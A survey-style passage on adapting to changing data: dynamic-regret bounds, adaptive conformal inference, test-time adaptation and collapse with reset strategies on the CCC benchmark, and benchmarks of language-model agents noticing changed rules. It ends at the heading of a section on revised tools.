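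Low dynamic regret over the whole stream is still achievable. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, introduced MASTER, a method for agents that learn from rewards. It starts copies of an ordinary algorithm at random times and for different durations, and always follows the active copy with the shortest duration. Short runs can reveal large changes quickly, and long runs can reveal small ones. Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. MASTER starts over if rewards fall well below these estimates, or if a copy earns much more than an earlier estimate.

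If the environment has $L$ stretches without change and a total change of $\Delta$, the dynamic regret is at most of the order of

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\; \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\},$$

apart from logarithms. This is the best possible order even for an agent that knows $L$ and $\Delta$. Over a million steps, $\sqrt{LT}$ is 1% of the maximum total reward for $L = 100$ and 10% for $L = 10{,}000$. Tasks that never reset are an exception. There MASTER needs to know $L$, $\Delta$ or how long it can take to get from one situation to another, or else it has a higher regret.

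Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the factors that such formulas leave out. They proved that MASTER's tests for change can't trigger in runs shorter than about 1.24 billion steps. In those runs, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random, and in simulated bandits it did worse than methods with a dedicated change detector. Its regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret until $4 \times 10^{14}$ steps. They also note that if the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, even the best possible regret grows in proportion to time.

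### Adaptive conformal inference

A learner can aim to report its uncertainty accurately, which is a more modest goal than low loss. Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a set of values that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It scores each past outcome by its distance from the prediction, finds the threshold that 90% of those scores fall below, and includes every candidate value whose score is also below it. This works if the order of the data carries no information. In a drifting stream, the past scores may be too low or too high for new data.

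Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the size of the set after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and let $\alpha_t$ be the miss rate that the method asks for at step $t$. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a larger set. If $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

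With their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every value and the next outcome can't be a miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and the next outcome must be a miss. As a result, $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$. The sum of all the updates is therefore limited too, which gives

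$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1 - \alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This holds for any sequence of data, under any pattern of shift. With $\gamma = 0.005$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the average miss rate is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 1.8 points after 10,000.

In tests on stock-market volatility, the method kept coverage (the share of true values inside the prediction set) near 90% over two-year windows. Ordinary conformal prediction failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But the method's coverage swung much more widely unless each score was divided by the predicted volatility, which kept the scores fairly stable over time. Good coverage in a particular year still depends on a stable pattern, even though the long-run guarantee does not.

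Gibbs and Candès also bound the coverage error at a single step, assuming the environment follows fixed random rules. Let $\alpha_t^*$ be the setting that gives exactly the target coverage. Even with the best step size and ideal scores, the bound allows a typical coverage error of about 12 percentage points if $\alpha_t^*$ moves by 0.0001 per step on average, and 21 points if it moves by 0.001. The best step size depends on how fast $\alpha_t^*$ moves, so a volatility shift can make a well-chosen step size too small or too large.

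Gibbs and Candès (2022) address this problem with their later method, DtACI, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. DtACI runs eight step sizes in parallel and favours those that have done well recently. They tested it on a second-order shift in which the jumps in the data became twenty times larger and later shrank again. DtACI adjusted both times, while AgACI, an earlier method that weights its whole history about equally, was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it again. DtACI was slightly worse on data that didn't change, and its long-run coverage can be slightly off target. Giving older data steadily more weight would remove this bias, but Gibbs and Candès recommend that only if the size of the shifts is known to be stable.

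*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines learners started at different times, as SAOL does. The method has low regret on intervals of all lengths at once, whereas DtACI is tuned for one chosen length.

### When average coverage hides a bad period

Suppose an electricity company uses the original method, with $\gamma = 0.005$, to predict daily demand. There are 900 calm days followed by 100 days of storms:

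| | Days | Hits | Coverage | $\alpha_t$ at start | $\alpha_t$ at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 900 | 882 | 98% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Storms | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Average coverage is exactly on target, but the predictions fail on 82 of the 100 days when the company needs them most. During the calm period, the method has too many hits, so it keeps shrinking its sets. The sets are then far too small when the storms come, and the misses cancel the earlier surplus of hits.

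A larger step size makes this less likely. Since $\alpha_t$ can move by at most $1 + 2\gamma$ in total, the number of misses in any stretch of time can exceed the target by at most $(1 + 2\gamma)/\gamma$. This limit is 202 for $\gamma = 0.005$, which is too large to restrict a 100-day storm, and 22 for $\gamma = 0.05$, which would allow at most 32 misses during the storm. But the larger step size would also make the size of the sets fluctuate more on ordinary days.

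Good average coverage doesn't require a model. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "trivial predictor" that cycles between sets containing every value and sets containing none. With nine full sets for every empty one, it has exactly 90% coverage at the end of each cycle on any data. Bhatnagar and colleagues require low regret in addition to coverage because it rules out this predictor.

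Strict control of the average can make individual prediction sets worse even when nothing changes. Over a million independent predictions, a perfectly calibrated method with a 10% miss rate would typically be about 300 misses away from the expected 100,000. The bound for $\gamma = 0.005$ allows a difference of only 181, so the method must sometimes make its sets too large or too small to correct the count. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that if the permitted gap between average and target coverage shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, a method can satisfy it on every sequence and still match ordinary conformal prediction on unchanging data, apart from constant factors. A tighter limit forces larger errors at individual steps. Maintaining the target miss rate on arbitrary sequences can also require longer sets. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency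 Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) proves that a method whose sets are nearly as short as the best fixed interval must miss several times more often than the target on some sequences.

The updates also need the true value after every prediction. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that receives the correct label only when it requests it instead of predicting. The aim is to control both coverage and the share of such requests. If the learner requests labels on 5% of steps, it receives about one label in a 20-step spell of new conditions, so several short spells may pass before it has much evidence of a change.

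## Adapting a deployed model without labels

A roadside camera receives a steady supply of new images without correct labels. Test-time adaptation uses such unlabelled inputs to update a model while it is in use. Adaptive risk minimization prepares the model for these updates by simulating them during training, while Tent and its successors start from an ordinary trained model.

### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed to make a model more confident about the new images. They measure its uncertainty about an image by the entropy of its prediction,

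$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely. Confident predictions are more often right, and corrupted images tend to produce higher entropy, so lowering the entropy might also lower the error.

Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale each signal $x$ inside the network:

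$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

It repeats four steps for each batch of images:

1. Calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each signal from the current batch, in place of the values from training.
2. Predict the labels.
3. Change $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy of these predictions.
4. Keep the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the next batch.

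The values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ start afresh with every batch, but the changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ accumulate.

On ImageNet-C, recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alone gave an error of 49.9%, and the full method, Tent, reduced it to 44.0%. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% without adaptation to 79.8%.

### How confident errors lead to collapse

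Suppose the roadside classifier only has to tell lorries from cars. It gives each image a score $z$, and the probability of a lorry is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, so a positive score means "lorry". Suppose also that adaptation can change only one number, $b$, which the model adds to every score. To lower the entropy of one image, the update pushes $b$ in proportion to

$$z\,p\,(1 - p).$$

This has the same sign as $z$, so each image pushes $b$ towards the answer that the model already prefers, right or wrong.

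In thick fog, lorries score 1.2 and cars score −0.8 before any adaptation. Half the vehicles are lorries, and the model labels every vehicle correctly. But the lorries push slightly harder than the cars:

| $b$ | Probability of "lorry" for a lorry | Probability of "lorry" for a car | Push from a lorry | Push from a car | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 31% | +0.21 | −0.17 | +0.04 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 40% | +0.22 | −0.10 | +0.13 |
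| 0.8 | 88% | 50% | +0.21 | 0 | +0.21 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 60% | +0.18 | +0.10 | +0.28 |

As $b$ grows, the cars offset less of the push, so the net push gets stronger. Once $b$ passes 0.8, the model labels the cars as lorries, and they start to push in the same direction. Accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%, but the average entropy, which Tent minimises, has fallen too, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

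The same rule helps when the classes are further apart. If lorries score 2.4 and cars −1.6, the cars push $b$ harder than the lorries do (0.22 against 0.18), and $b$ moves until the scores balance at 2 and −2. In this example, the balance is stable only if the balanced scores are more than about 1.54 from zero. In the thick fog, the balanced scores would be 1 and −1, so any small imbalance grows.

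Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) simulated a similar failure in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*. Their classifier had to separate two overlapping bell curves, centred on 0 and 2, and kept updating its estimate of each curve from its own labels. It stayed accurate when those labels were left unchanged. When the researchers flipped a tenth of its correct labels for one class at each step, the estimate for the other class gradually spread until it covered all the data. In their analysis, the risk of this failure depends on how similar the classes are, how common each one is, how many labels are wrong and how large the updates are.

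Real networks fail in a similar way. After 20 passes through a set of corrupted photographs, a network adapted with a method called RoTTA labelled almost every animal as a deer and most vehicles as aeroplanes.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, define a model as collapsed when it is less accurate than the unadapted model. They reproduced collapse in a very small network by adding noise in a direction that had little to do with the classes. Adapting the network with Tent first improved its accuracy, but the network then began to use the noise to make confident predictions. Its weights also grew, but in a full-sized network this growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed, so it would be a poor early warning.

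### Continually Changing Corruptions

A short test can miss a model's slow collapse. The usual long test joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C into a stream of 750,000 images. Some corruptions were much harder than others, so a drop in accuracy could come from either a damaged model or a harder corruption. The stream also switched abruptly between corruptions, unlike real changes such as dusk, which are gradual.

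Press and colleagues built a benchmark without these problems, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC):

1. Choose two corruptions, such as motion blur and snow, and divide the severity of each into steps of 0.25 between 0 and 5.
2. Apply every combination of severities to 5,000 images, and measure the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50, a widely used image network.
3. Find a path from the first corruption alone to the second alone along which this accuracy stays near a target. Each step on the path either weakens the first corruption or strengthens the second.
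4. Draw 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each step, depending on the chosen speed.
5. At the end of the path, choose a new corruption and continue, until the run has 7.5 million images.

The targets were about 34% for the easy level, 17% for medium and 2% for hard. Each level was run at three speeds and with three orders of corruptions, for a total of 27 runs. Measuring the difficulty of all the combinations took 463 million corrupted images.

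The study compared Tent with several methods designed to be more stable. CoTTA learns from predictions averaged over altered copies of each image and restores 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. EATA ignores uncertain or repetitive predictions and penalises changes to important weights. ETA is EATA without the penalty. RDumb, the new baseline, runs ETA but resets the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images.

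This table gives the average accuracy of ResNet-50 in per cent:

| Method | Older test, 750,000 images | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ recomputed | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
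| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA came second on the older test but collapsed almost completely on medium CCC. CoTTA did worse than an unadapted model at all three difficulty levels, even though it was designed for long streams. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each batch never caused a collapse, presumably because errors can't carry over from one batch to the next.

Resets work because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On a separate set of corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A model that is reset every 1,000 steps therefore spends most of its time near its peak accuracy.

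EATA's good result didn't carry over to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On medium CCC, the unadapted transformer's accuracy was 42.0%, EATA's was 38.5%, and RDumb's was 50.2%. The older test didn't reveal this failure, since EATA scored 44.4% on it and the unadapted transformer 40.1%. Increasing EATA's penalty by half reduced its accuracy on medium CCC to 27.8%, and doubling the penalty reduced it to 16.5%.

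RDumb isn't always safe either. With another transformer, Swin, it scored 8.0% on hard CCC, compared with 9.3% without adaptation.

### The assumption behind a fixed reset interval

A reset removes accumulated errors along with anything useful the model has learned. Choosing a fixed interval therefore means guessing how soon the errors will outweigh the benefits, which depends on the pace of change. Press and colleagues chose 1,000 steps, the best of six intervals they tried on four corruptions held out from the main tests. On those corruptions, every interval from 500 to 2,000 steps gave an accuracy between 46.0% and 46.7%, so the choice within that range mattered little.

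RDumb may work less well under other patterns of shift. A transition on medium CCC typically has 34 steps, so between two resets RDumb processes almost two complete transitions at the fastest speed but less than half of one at the slowest. If the roadside camera photographs 2,000 vehicles a day, the 64,000 images between resets take 32 days. That period covers eight spells of weather if fog and rain alternate every four days, and 32 if they alternate daily.

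*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) measured the harm from badly timed resets. On hard CCC, about 40% of RDumb's resets reduced accuracy over the next ten batches, by 11.6 points on average, while the others raised it by only 4.3 points. On average, a reset immediately lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and the model needed 214 batches to recover from a harmful one. Resets were still worthwhile, because ETA scored just 0.3% without them.

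Hoang and colleagues compared three intervals on streams that cycled 20 times through 15 corruptions, with 10,000 images of each. These are the average errors in per cent:

| Reset after | CIFAR-10-C, 10 classes | CIFAR-100-C, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| 10,000 images (one corruption) | 26.0 | 43.6 |
| 150,000 images (one full cycle) | 24.8 | 35.4 |

Resetting exactly when the corruption changed was the worst choice on CIFAR-100-C. One reset per cycle was best on both datasets, but an operator would have to know the cycle's length in advance.

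Lim and colleagues tested irregularly timed shifts using a version of hard CCC in which each corruption lasted for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random. Their base method, ROID, continually blends the original weights into the adapted ones. Adding RDumb's resets to ROID raised accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% on a regular stream, but lowered it slightly on the irregular stream, from 16.5% to 16.0%.

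RDumb's accuracy was higher on the irregular stream, so this doesn't prove that irregular timing harms it. ROID was more stable there and no longer benefited from the resets. With ETA as the base method, resets still raised accuracy from 1.8% to 11.9%. The result comes from a single order of corruptions, but it suggests that resetting on a fixed schedule can stop helping when the timing changes.

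### Resetting when the predictions change

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) replaces the fixed reset schedule with a drift detector. One version keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the prediction entropy, and resets the model when the current entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations above or below the mean. Another version tracks how far the predicted class probabilities have moved from a reference based on earlier predictions. Both versions can use a full reset or a soft one, which moves the weights halfway back to their original values.

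Mishra tested them with ResNet-50 on medium CCC, using shorter runs of one million images. The columns give accuracy in per cent by the number of images per step, so the fastest drift is on the left:

| Method | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15.8 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| RDumb | 37.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| Entropy detector, full reset | 43.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 |
| Entropy detector, soft reset | 40.2 | 40.6 | 44.3 |
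| Probability detector, full reset | 42.7 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Probability detector, soft reset | 43.4 | 37.8 | 43.8 |

The entropy detector with full resets was much less sensitive to the pace of change than RDumb. From the slowest drift to the fastest, the detector lost 2.1 points and RDumb lost 7.3, so the detector's lead grew from 0.5 points to 5.7. The soft resets did worse than RDumb in four of six cases.

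Mishra compared three thresholds on medium CCC itself and found 2.5 to be the best, so the results may be too optimistic. A different dataset might need another value. The detector also can't distinguish a change in the images from damage to the model. If collapse is gradual enough, the running mean will follow the entropy down and the detector may never react.

Resetting a model on a schedule can work better than resetting it in response to the data. Lim and colleagues added several reset rules to ROID and averaged the accuracy over the three levels of CCC, using one stream per level. ROID alone scored 33.9%, and RDumb's schedule raised this to 34.5%. SAR's rule, which resets after extremely confident predictions, lowered it to 31.7%, and DA-TTA's rule, which resets when the data move far from the training distribution, lowered it to 32.4%.

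### Choosing how much of the network to reset

The method that Lim and colleagues propose, ASR, looks for signs that the model is predicting too few classes. For each batch, it averages the model's raw scores and converts them into class probabilities $\hat p_c$. The concentration of the predictions is

$$C_t = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c.$$

With 1,000 classes, this ranges from −6.9 when all classes are equally likely to 0 when one class has all the probability. ASR compares it with its own moving average $\bar C_{t-1}$ and resets part of the network whenever $C_t$ is higher. The share of layers to reset is

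$$0.5 + 20\,(C_t - \bar C_{t-1}),$$

up to a maximum of 1. An excess of 0.01 therefore resets 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 resets them all. ASR starts with the layers closest to the output, because damage from wrong labels tends to begin there.

ASR also keeps an average of the adapted weights from earlier periods so that it can recover useful knowledge after a reset. It pulls the weights that were important in those periods back towards this average. The pull is stronger when the adapted model's predictions often differ from the original model's, which ASR treats as a sign of a large shift.

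The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three orderings of the corruptions, with ROID as the base method. ReservoirTTA (2025) is another add-on, designed for environments that evolve and recur.

| Method | Medium: 1,000 | Medium: 2,000 | Medium: 5,000 | Hard: 1,000 | Hard: 2,000 | Hard: 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 38.8 | 40.5 | 42.1 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| with RDumb | 38.4 | 40.1 | 41.6 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 16.9 |
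| with ReservoirTTA | 40.0 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| with ASR | 41.1 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 21.8 | 23.5 |

ASR was best at every speed, and its lead over RDumb stayed nearly constant, at about 3 points on the medium level and 7 on the hard one. This differs from Mishra's results, where the advantage came mainly from fast drift, and suggests that better timing explains only part of ASR's gain.

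Tests on single streams support this. The complete method averaged 38.3% over the three levels. Its average fell to 35.4% when every reset covered the whole network, compared with 34.5% from RDumb's schedule. It fell to 35.9% when adaptively timed resets were replaced with one every 20,000 steps. With a reset every 1,000 steps, the interval RDumb uses, the method scored only 7.7%, so the best interval depends on the rest of the method as well as on the data.

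### Shifts that recur

If old conditions return, a full reset discards knowledge that the model could have used again. Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four corruptions 20 times, with 5,000 images of each. They report these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 20 | Average of all cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| PeTTA | 11.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 12.7 |
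| ROID | 35.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| ROID with RDumb | 35.6 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 31.5 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 36.8 |
| ROID with ASR | 35.7 | 40.4 | 43.0 | 41.6 |

RDumb resets every 3.2 cycles here, and its accuracy dropped in cycles 4, 7 and 10. ROID did better without these resets, while ASR kept improving. ASR also kept improving when the corruptions switched quickly and lasted for random periods, with accuracy rising from 35.1% to 41.3%. When ASR was added to ETA in the regular cycle, though, it was less accurate than ETA alone for the first seven cycles.

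PeTTA, which Hoang and colleagues designed for recurring shifts, adapts the model without resetting it. It measures how far the network's internal representation of each class has moved from its original position. As this distance grows, PeTTA makes smaller updates and pulls the weights more strongly towards their original values. It also penalizes predictions that differ from the original model's.

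PeTTA did much better in its designers' tests than in the table. Over 20 cycles of all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, its error fell from 65.3% to 60.2%, while RDumb's stayed near 73%. But the designers reset RDumb every 1,000 images instead of every 64,000, and used RoTTA as RDumb's base method. They also report average accuracies of 36% for PeTTA and 25% for RDumb on CCC, apparently at the medium level. Press and colleagues had measured 38.9% for RDumb at that level, and Lim and colleagues measured only 22.6% for PeTTA. The ranking of these methods therefore depends heavily on who implemented them.

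### Adapting or leaving the model alone

The potential gains are large. ASR with ROID raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 41.7% to 53.6% on medium CCC and from 14.8% to 28.1% on hard CCC. An operator has to weigh such gains against the time the model might spend in collapse.

The better a model is without adaptation, the less risk of collapse is worth accepting. Suppose adaptation raises accuracy from 42% to 52% while it works, but accuracy falls to 1% after a collapse. If the model is collapsed for a share $s$ of the time, its average accuracy is $52 - 51s$ per cent, which is below 42% once $s$ exceeds about 20%. For a weaker model that adaptation raises from 17% to 39%, and that also falls to 1% after a collapse, $s$ would have to exceed about 58% before adaptation lowered average accuracy.

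An adaptation method that succeeds in a trial can still collapse later. In the ImageNet-C test by Hoang and colleagues, TRIBE had a lower error than the unadapted model for ten cycles, but in cycle 12 its error reached 96.5%, compared with 82.0% without adaptation.

Adaptation can also fail immediately if batches are too small or their images too similar. With only four images per batch on an easy CCC stream, ASR had an accuracy of 25.6% and RDumb 17.9%, compared with 33.9% for the unadapted model. A convoy of lorries could fill a whole batch from the roadside camera with similar images. When Hoang and colleagues grouped similar labels together in a stream of CIFAR-10-C images, EATA had an error of 81.6% in the first cycle, compared with 43.5% without adaptation. In a comparable test by Lim and colleagues with 1,000 classes, EATA did only 0.3 points worse when the labels were grouped.

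Speed matters too. In one test, ASR took 0.200 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for RDumb on the same base method. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* compares 15 methods on streams that continue while the model adapts, and finds that simple, fast methods can beat more sophisticated ones because they adapt to more of the data.

These methods cannot correct for a concept shift such as the new rule on scooters, because lowering the entropy only makes the model more confident in its old answers.

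An operator who does adapt the model can keep an unchanged copy. If the two disagree, the operator can tell that the model has changed, but not which copy is right. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes a method, AETTA, that estimates accuracy without labels by switching off random parts of the network and checking how often the predictions disagree. Labelling a few images by hand is a more direct check. A model with 50% accuracy has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting ten independent images all wrong, so ten labels are enough to detect a complete collapse. Detecting a drop from 50% to 46% with reasonable confidence takes about 600 labels.

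## Language-model agents when the rules of their environment change

A language-model agent repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, receives the result as text and chooses its next action. The model's weights usually stay fixed after deployment, but the agent can still adapt because each action depends on the text it has received so far.

### How an agent with fixed weights adapts

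A language-model agent chooses its actions based on the text in its context. If a call fails because a parameter has a new name, the error message enters the context and the next call can use the new name. Sequence models that infer change points from earlier digits adapt in the same way. A context has a limited length and usually ends with the task, so many agents also store notes or records of past tasks in a memory and copy some of them into later contexts. An agent can also explore, taking actions mainly to gain information, such as reading a tool's documentation before using it.

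All three can leave an agent with outdated information. The context still contains results from before a change, usually with nothing to mark them as old. An agent can also apply a rule from memory in tasks that begin long after the rule has lapsed. An agent that seems to know the rules may stop exploring, so it never collects evidence that they have changed.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) documents this last effect. Agents with past experience in their context took fewer turns to search or read code when fixing software, and looked up less about their surroundings in ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments. This saves time if nothing has changed, but gives the agents fewer chances to notice a change.

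An agent in a changing environment needs to learn unfamiliar rules, notice when a known rule no longer applies, and adjust how often it checks for changes. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another, so they need separate tests.

### Learning unfamiliar rules

The best agents now learn unfamiliar rules very well. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into turn-based visual games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists November 2026 scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Some other recent models scored far lower, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 2.6% in the same month.

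The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that decides what the model receives at each step. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. A provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives scores in per cent from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

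| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning effort | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness with 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its context. The model itself did not change, so the gain comes from what the context retains of earlier steps.

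ARC Prize says it tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. It doesn't list detecting that a known rule no longer applies, so a perfect score doesn't establish that an agent can do this.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents learn over repeated attempts at 20 text games with new or counterintuitive rules. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch but not by working hard. An agent plays each game five or ten times and can use its experience from earlier attempts. With the same harness for all 11 models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average normalised score, 61.0, and GPT-5 Mini had the lowest, 22.3.

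The best human players peaked higher than Opus 5.5, at 84.3 against 80.1, but averaged lower, at 53.5. The comparison of peaks favours people because the human peak is the best of 21 to 30 players in each game, while each agent had only three trials.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of storing experience. With the model Kimi K3, an agent given the complete record of earlier attempts improved by 16.9 points between its early and late attempts. An agent using EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt, had the same average score but improved by only 1.8 points. With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest had the higher average, 51.3 against 48.2 for the complete record.

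An agent that keeps records of its observations can go back to the evidence. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, an EvoTest agent saw one combination fail and then added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. A summary like this can be wrong even when the environment hasn't changed. If the agent kept only the summary, then after a change it couldn't recheck the observations behind the rule.

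In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change before each attempt but the rules don't. Li and colleagues compared these games with versions that stayed the same. The table gives the average improvement per attempt, in points:

| Model | Same details every time | New details every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
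| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when nothing changed, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the details changed. In a game about pleasing a boss, Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch, while Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses. Some agents remembered a successful choice by its position on a menu and chose the same position again after the menu had changed.

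### Noticing that a rule has lapsed

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules partway through a task without telling the agent. The agent has a role in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. It receives cases with eight numerical fields each and picks one of four actions, from the mildest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule determines which fields matter and how they combine.

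Some of these rules compare each relevant field $x_j$ with a threshold $t_j$:

$$m_j = d_j\,(x_j - t_j).$$

The direction $d_j$ is $+1$ if high values call for a stronger intervention and $-1$ if low values do. In one family of rules, all conditions must hold, so the smallest $m_j$ determines the outcome. In another, one condition is enough, so the largest $m_j$ determines it. The other two families use a weighted sum and an order of priority.

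Suppose a bank's rule requires strong action on large payments from new accounts, and both thresholds are 0. A payment with a scaled amount of 0.6 and a scaled account age of −0.4 has margins of 0.6 and 0.4, and the result is the smaller margin, 0.4. If the direction for account age reverses, the second margin and the result both become −0.4, so the same payment now requires a milder action.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases, or probes, and see how well each action would do on them. After batch 5, 6 or 7, one field stops being relevant, another becomes relevant, and the effect of a different field reverses. The agent's probes and the scores it earned stay in its context, but its past cases and actions do not. A sudden fall in its scores can therefore alert it to the change.

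Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 256 episodes. In the table, an accuracy of 0 matches random choice and 100 is perfect, with partial credit for nearly optimal actions. The last column shows how well the rule changes the agent reported match the real ones, with penalties for both missed changes and false reports.

| Model | Accuracy | Different probes per episode | Recognition of the change |
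|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 13 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 8 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

The two weakest models barely learned the original rule, so their scores couldn't fall much. The other six lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. They had about as many batches to learn the new rule as the old one, so lack of time doesn't explain the gap.

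Many agents apparently didn't realise that their evidence was stale. In 36% of the episodes that allowed a comparison, the agent described the rule identically before and after the change; for GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 66%. Reversals were harder to notice than replacements. Agents identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and did the opposite in only 4.1%. A reversed field still matters, so an agent can keep using it and be wrong only about its effect.

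Repeating an old probe is a direct way to detect a change, because a different result for the same case means the rule has changed. Most models recognized the change better in episodes where they repeated more probes. But when Wang and colleagues required agents to probe more, average accuracy fell by 2.0 points. They suspect the agents chose uninformative probes, though they didn't measure probe quality directly.

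Accuracy rose by 6.2 points on average when the rule never changed, and by 9.4 points when the rule changed but past cases stayed in the context. Qwen3.8-27B, however, explored much less and became less accurate when past cases were available, probably because it relied on cases from before the change. Extra context can therefore help most agents but mislead one that doesn't check whether it still applies.

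### Tools that developers revise

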